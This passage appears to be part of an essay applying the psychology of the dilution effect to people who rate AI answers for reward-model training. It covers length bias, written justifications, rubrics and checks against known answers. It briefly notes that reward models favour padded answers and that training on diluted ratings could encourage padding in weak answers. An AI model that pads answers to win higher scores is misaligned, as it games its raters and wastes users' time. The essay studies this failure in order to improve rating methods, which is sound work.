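Tetlock and Boettger predicted that facts as remote as methane storms on Jupiter would not dilute judgments, and added that a speaker who mentioned such things would lose credibility and might even seem insane. But a listener who doubts the speaker's sanity should also doubt the speaker's claim that Robert studies 31 hours a week, a complication they did not pursue. Suppose the listener would be 80% sure that Robert gets good grades if the claim were reliable and 50% sure if it were worthless. If hearing about the storms makes the listener think these two possibilities are equally likely, the listener's confidence falls from 80% to 65%. An absurd fact could therefore weaken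 a judgment by discrediting the useful fact beside it, even if the listener found no meaning in the absurd one.

The prediction would also do little to distinguish the conversational account from the idea that people judge by resemblance. The weather on Jupiter is not a feature of Robert, so it can't make him less like a typical hard worker. If confirmed, the prediction would count most against simple averaging, which implies some dilution from any fact that gets any weight.

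Nobody appears to have run the test with facts as remote as these. The nearest evidence comes from Fein and Hilton, who studied how closely people's intention to vote for a candidate followed their attitude to the candidate's party. As in their earlier studies, irrelevant facts had more effect when they sounded like clues to character. We would expect this if dilution fades as facts become harder to interpret, but even the dull facts in this study were about the candidate.

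A proper test would include the storms on Jupiter and a meaningless fact about Robert, such as the last digit of his student number. It would also ask participants how much they believed the statement about his study hours. If mentioning the storms reduced that belief and mentioning the student number did not, any dilution from the storms would have come from doubts about the speaker.

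## What this implies for people told to rate AI answers thoroughly

Developers of AI systems pay people to score or compare the systems' answers. Many of these raters are told to read everything carefully and explain their judgments. Irrelevant facts had the most influence under similar conditions in the 1989 research.

The ratings help to determine how the systems behave. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, outline the usual method, which OpenAI used in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

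1. Raters read a question and two answers, and choose the better answer.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives every answer a score.
3. Developers adjust the AI system so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

A standard formula links the scores to the raters' choices:

probability that people prefer answer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

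If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person chooses A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's score is 1 point higher and to 88% if it is 2 points higher. The reward model therefore learns how far apart the two scores should be from how consistently people choose one answer over the other.

Developers also use ratings to test their systems, by counting how often people prefer one system's answers to another's. To save money, they often replace the raters with an automated judge, a language model that chooses between answers, but they still need human ratings to check it.

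### What the instructions ask for

In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings in seven languages to check automated judges. They told raters to "Carefully read the user's instruction and the two responses", then compare the answers on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Raters had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, or 10 to 15 sentences per pair of answers, and could not give vague reasons. They took 12 minutes per pair on average.

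Other projects make similar demands. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large collection of human ratings, ask raters to justify each answer's helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words and briefly explain which answer is better. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their raters they could not accept submissions lacking detail or care.

These raters are accountable much like the students who expected an interview. They know in advance that they must explain themselves, and they usually don't know what the person reading their explanations thinks of the answers. In the PRIMEAPE project, the head of the rating team read the explanations for English, French and Spanish, and another rater read them for the other languages. The instructions also contain a hint like the one in the 1989 interview announcement. Having to supply plenty of detail gives a rater a reason to find something to say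 about every paragraph.

### Two speakers

In the dilution experiments, the researcher chose what to say about Robert. A rater deals with two speakers. The AI system wrote the answer for a user, and the organisation that set the task chose the question, selected the answers and wrote the instructions.

Both the AI system and the organisation that requests the rating can give a rater reason to assume that a detail is relevant. Suppose an answer about the health benefits of exercise includes a paragraph on the history of the ancient Olympics. A rater who treats the AI system as a helpful speaker will assume that the paragraph is relevant to health. A rater who knows that chatbots ramble may not. But the organisation asked this rater to read and judge the whole answer, which suggests that the paragraph matters to the score even if it doesn't matter to the user.

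The rating form is also a message from the organisation, and asking which answer is safer implies that one of them might be. The PRIMEAPE raters mostly did not act on this hint. They called 94.6% of their safety comparisons and 72.4% of their truthfulness comparisons a tie. Most of the questions were harmless (one asked how polar bears stay warm), so the safety ties were probably correct. Having to write a reason evidently did not push these raters into inventing differences. However, a tie is also the mildest verdict available, so we cannot tell from the ties whether the raters were diluting their judgments.

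### What the experiments predict

Nobody appears to have tested dilution directly in people who rate AI answers, but earlier experiments lead to clear predictions, which this invented example illustrates. Raters score answers from 1 to 7, so the midpoint is 4. One answer is strong and the other is weak. Someone adds irrelevant paragraphs to both, and some raters have to justify their scores.

| What raters read and do (invented figures) | Strong answer | Weak answer | Gap |
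|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant content only | 6.2 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| The same, plus irrelevant paragraphs | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| The same, and raters must justify their scores | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The irrelevant paragraphs make the scores 27% less extreme, or 55% less extreme when raters must justify their scores. Both reductions are smaller than those Tetlock and Boettger found for Robert's grades.

The strong answer still gets the higher average score in every row, but because individual scores vary, raters will prefer it less often as the gap shrinks. If scores vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a rater will score the strong answer higher about 98% of the time when the gap is 4.4, 93% when it is 3.2, and 83% when it is 2.0. By the formula above, a reward model trained on those choices would put the two answers about 3.9 points apart in the first case and only 1.6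 in the last. Training on choices from raters who had to be thorough would therefore make the model understate the difference between good and bad answers.

Human choices between AI answers are already rather unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and chose the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices where one answer was called only "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers did not use them to test models. Nothing in the study suggests that irrelevant content caused the inconsistency. But if dilution turns judgments of "much better" into "slightly better", it will produce more of the ratings that researchers find least useful.

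In the second row's predictions, irrelevant paragraphs lower the strong answer's rating by 0.6 points and raise the weak answer's by the same amount. Training on such ratings would discourage padding in good answers but encourage it in bad ones, where it does more to hide flaws.

### Do raters prefer longer answers?

The prediction that padding hurts good answers seems to conflict with length preference, the tendency of raters or automated judges to favour longer answers. The PRIMEAPE raters chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the bias in human preferences as "consistent but modest", with chosen answers slightly longer on average than rejected ones. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer but not safer.

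Over three rounds in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to treat dense answers with many references as good ones, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also missed contradictions and factual errors that the density concealed. One interpretation in the paper is that people expect a chatbot to offer context they did not ask for.

Most of this evidence comes from answers that differ in content as well as length. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that they therefore cannot isolate the effect of wordiness in their figures. A longer answer may win because it covers more of the question, in which case the rater is right to prefer it.

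To separate length from content, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and had a language model lengthen an answer to each while changing nothing else. The model then shortened the longer answer, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in length. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

Raters preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time, while reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time. With about 100 pairs, the margin of error on the raters' figure is roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the true figure is very probably below half. People seem to like longer answers when the extra length adds something, but reward models tend to favour length even when it doesn't. In the PRIMEAPE results, automated judges also favoured longer answers more often than people did, and for overall quality the difference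 was greatest where one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

The 33.7% is weak evidence of dilution. Dilution predicts that padding makes good answers seem worse, and the original answers were probably mostly good because they came from a capable model. But ordinary dislike of long-winded writing predicts the same result. The added words were also mostly not irrelevant facts. In one example, a statement that exercise reduces stress became a longer phrase about the stress hormone cortisol, which is still on the subject.

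To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to know how good each answer was before they added anything to it:

| If this is what drives ratings | Padding makes a strong answer's score | Padding makes a weak answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Fall | Rise |
| Length preference | Rise | Rise |
| Treating padding as a fault | Fall | Fall |

Of the three explanations, only dilution predicts that padding will move ratings of complete and incomplete answers in opposite directions. But the other two together could produce the same pattern if raters resent padding in a complete answer and mistake it for effort in an incomplete one.

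*Judging the Judges* (2026) shows how to do part of this with automated judges. One test compares answers with expanded versions that are no better, and the other compares complete answers with versions that have been cut short. A judge that scores only length will prefer the longer text in both tests, while one that scores quality will prefer it only in the second. Three of the judges favoured the expansions and one leaned against them, but all usually recognised incomplete answers. The same tests would work with people, although detecting dilution would still require strong and weak answers.

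### Presumed relevance can explain either result

We can't predict from the conversational account which way padding will move a score. A rater who presumes that the paragraph on Olympia is relevant may count it as extra substance and score the answer higher for thoroughness. The evaluators who valued references regardless of their relevance may have reasoned this way. Another rater may also presume the paragraph is relevant, but find that it does little to show whether the answer is good, and give a more moderate score.

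So whether raters prefer or dislike longer answers isn't much evidence for or against the account. As with Robert, it more firmly predicts the effect of random selection. If raters learn that someone inserted paragraphs at random, those paragraphs should lose most of their influence, whether they had been raising or lowering the ratings.

Researchers could also ask raters, after they have scored an answer, what each paragraph contributed to it. Raters who saw a paragraph as extra substance should have given higher scores, and raters who were puzzled by it should have given scores closer to the middle. If the explanations are unrelated to the scores, assuming that a paragraph is relevant probably has little effect on how raters score.

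### Padding is a real fault

Mentioning tennis in a description of Robert doesn't make him a worse student, but an irrelevant paragraph in an answer does make the answer worse, because it wastes the user's time and may bury the part the user needs. The paragraph is therefore diagnostic of the answer's quality, and a rater who lowers the strong answer from 6.2 to 5.6 because of it may not be making a mistake.

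Raising the weak answer from 1.8 to 2.4 is harder to defend, because the paragraph on Olympia doesn't make a bad answer better. Higher scores for weak answers would therefore be a clearer sign of error than lower scores for strong ones, though a preference for longer answers could cause the increase as easily as dilution could.

The analogy holds better when raters score one quality at a time. Truthfulness is a separate question in the PRIMEAPE guidelines. If someone adds true statements about Olympia to an answer that is wrong about blood pressure, the claim about blood pressure is still wrong, and if the answer was right, it is still right. A rater asked whether the answer to the user's question is correct should give the same score with or without the addition. (A question about what share of the whole text is true would be different, because the extra true statements would raise that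 share.)

Another option is to leave the answer alone and put the irrelevant information beside it. The form could mention the answer's serial number or the day of the week the user asked. These facts can't be faults in the writing, but they are dull. Fein and Hilton found that dull facts dilute judgments very little, so a test that used them would need many raters.

### Do written reasons improve ratings?

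The 1989 result suggests that asking raters to justify their ratings could do harm. The best evidence from paid rating work suggests the opposite, though it concerns web pages, not AI answers. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small amounts for small tasks, to judge whether a web page was relevant to what someone was searching for. Some workers only gave a rating, while others also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support it.

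For each version of the task, the researchers collected five judgments on each of 700 pages. They compared these with trained assessors' judgments, first on whether a page was relevant and then on three levels: not relevant, relevant and highly relevant.

| Measure | Rating only | Rating plus excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| One worker's accuracy, two levels | 65% | 80% |
| One worker's accuracy, three levels | 47% | 64% |
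| Accuracy of five workers combined, two levels | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement among workers, two levels (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Experienced workers' average time per page | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

These are large improvements for two seconds' work, and they came from asking for the excerpts, since the researchers ignored what the excerpts contained. The accuracy on three levels is especially relevant to dilution because the trained assessors had put 76% of the pages in one of the two end categories. If the excerpts had made workers drift towards the middle category, accuracy should have fallen, but it rose by 17 points.

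A difference in effort is one likely explanation for why a written reason helps here when the prospect of an interview did harm in 1989. A worker who earns five cents a page is tempted to click and move on, and McDonnell and colleagues suggest that having to find a supporting passage removes much of that temptation. Accountability then corrects carelessness, as Lerner and Tetlock expect it to. Carelessness was a smaller problem for the students in 1989, who spent five minutes writing down their thoughts about a short description.

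The kind of reason raters are asked for probably matters as well. A worker who has to give an excerpt can pick the passage that decided the judgment and ignore the rest of the page. Students who were told in 1989 to expect an interview had reason to form a view on everything. Rating guidelines for AI answers vary between these extremes. A request for up to 250 words about one answer looks more like the interview, because a rater who has run out of important things to say still has space to fill.

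The improvement itself calls for some caution. Workers who disliked copying excerpts could choose another task, so those who remained may already have been more careful. The job was also to judge relevance, so workers were looking for irrelevant material rather than trying to judge something else despite it. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues) reports more reliable judgments too, but it is a journal version of the same work, also covering over 10,000 Mechanical Turk judgments, so it does not independently confirm the result. *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to roughly 25,000 judgments to study why workers and experts disagree.

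There is little evidence about how asking people to be thorough affects their ratings of AI answers. The raters in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment had to give detailed justifications, and they still usually rejected the longer version. This counts against the worry that asking raters for detail makes them prefer detailed answers. But every rater had to give detailed justifications, so we can't tell what they would have chosen otherwise.

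More is known about automated judges. Mikhailov and colleagues asked twelve of them to give reasons before their verdicts. When a judge rated all five criteria together, giving reasons raised its agreement with people by an average of 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. When it rated each criterion separately, the reasons were about twice as long and agreement fell by 1.5 points. The effects are small and language models are not people, so this is at most a hint that longer reasons are not better.

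The judges' reasons also gave little sign of a bad verdict, because they fitted the verdict whether it was right or wrong. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the reasons without the answers and asked which verdict the reasons supported. When the judge had disagreed with the human raters, readers inferred the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the human raters' verdict 2% of the time. A supervisor who checks human raters by reading their explanations could face the same difficulty, since a persuasive paragraph about Olympia would look like careful work.

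### Telling raters that irrelevance counts against an answer

The simplest remedy is to warn raters. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) includes an unusually complete warning in its guidelines for raters comparing long, AI-written research reports. The guidelines state that "longer reports are not automatically better" and that padding, repetition, material outside the scope of the question and drift into neighbouring topics should count against a report. They also warn raters against being impressed by headings, bold text or the number of citations.

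This warning is much more specific than the mild one in the 1989 experiment. If the conversational account is right, it should reduce dilution, because the organisation is no longer implying that every paragraph matters. If dilution comes from how people combine evidence, the warning should help less. Earlier experiments with warnings disagree on which explanation is right. Every rater received these guidelines, so the project cannot show what difference the warning made.

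The warning could also go too far. It makes irrelevant text something to penalize rather than ignore. That is right for an overall quality score, but raters might also lower the truthfulness score, which padding should not affect. They may also mistake useful context for padding. For example, a good answer to a question about a medicine's dose may well mention dangerous combinations, even though the user didn't ask about them.

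### Naming the deciding points first

The same guidelines require raters to write down what the question calls for before they read either report. Raters then read both reports in full without comparing them, and reread them side by side. Finally, they give the main reason for their choice in one to three sentences. Although the reading is thorough, the justification is short, so raters have little incentive to find a use for every paragraph.

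However, naming the deciding points first might increase dilution. A rater who is looking for evidence that exercise improves health may count the paragraph on Olympia as a failure to provide it, just as the shopper counted the upright tube against the toothpaste.

Scoring the points separately should reduce that risk. If raters score whether the answer covers the heart, mood and sleep, the paragraph on Olympia falls under none of these and can't raise or lower any of the three scores. The researchers who compared the research reports developed lists of this kind for automated judges, with about 13 criteria for each question. In one list, for a report on common network failures, the things the report should do have weights of up to 5, which add up to 34. Irrelevant information has a weight of −1. If the weighted scores are added up, a serious digression lowers a report's score by about 3%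 of the available points, however good or bad the rest of it is.

Such a list treats padding as a fault without letting it dilute anything else. There is also some encouraging evidence that people would find these lists a good basis for judgment. When an automated judge applied general criteria for good reports, its scores matched people's preferences in 48.8% of comparisons, no better than chance. With criteria that GPT-5 wrote for each question, the figure was 60.8%, and with criteria from the best specially trained model it was 65.7%. The human experts agreed with each other on 71.4% of comparisons, so 65.7% is fairly close to the best one could hope for.

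Kemmelmeier's participants still diluted their judgments after sorting the facts, and stopped only when they removed the useless ones. Raters could likewise strike out the irrelevant paragraphs, score the rest for correctness, and score the padding separately. This takes longer, and a rater who strikes out too much could remove a mistake along with the padding.

### Checking scores against known answers

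Organisations can also include answers whose proper rating they already know. This makes raters answerable for their results as well as their reasoning, and it can give them the kind of feedback the students in 1989 never got. In the research-report project, raters first had to agree with the researchers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. After that, 5% of the pairs in every batch had a known answer. Raters whose accuracy on these fell below 80% over a run of 50 items had to stop and retrain.

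Feedback at this rate is slow. The project allowed at most 30 pairs a day, which would include one or two with a known answer. If the run of 50 counts only those pairs, a rater needs about 33 working days to finish it. If it counts all pairs, the verdict depends on two or three known answers. More frequent checks would teach raters faster but require more work from experts, who have to agree on each known answer. McDonnell and colleagues avoided such checks partly because of this extra work, and partly because the checks suit questions with a single correct answer better than matters of taste.

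Checks on pairs would also miss most dilution. A rater who scores a strong answer only 2.0 points above a weak one, instead of 4.4, still ranks the strong one higher and will usually pass. Padding may also have swayed the experts who set the correct answers for the check, in which case it would train raters to make the same mistake.

For a more suitable check, an organisation could take answers to factual questions, some known to be right and others wrong, and add true but irrelevant paragraphs to copies of them. It would send the two versions of each answer to different raters and ask only how correctly the version they see answers the user's question. If the padded versions score closer to the midpoint at both ends of the scale, the irrelevant details are diluting the raters' judgments. Requiring written reasons from a random half of the raters would then show whether thoroughness makes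 the dilution worse.
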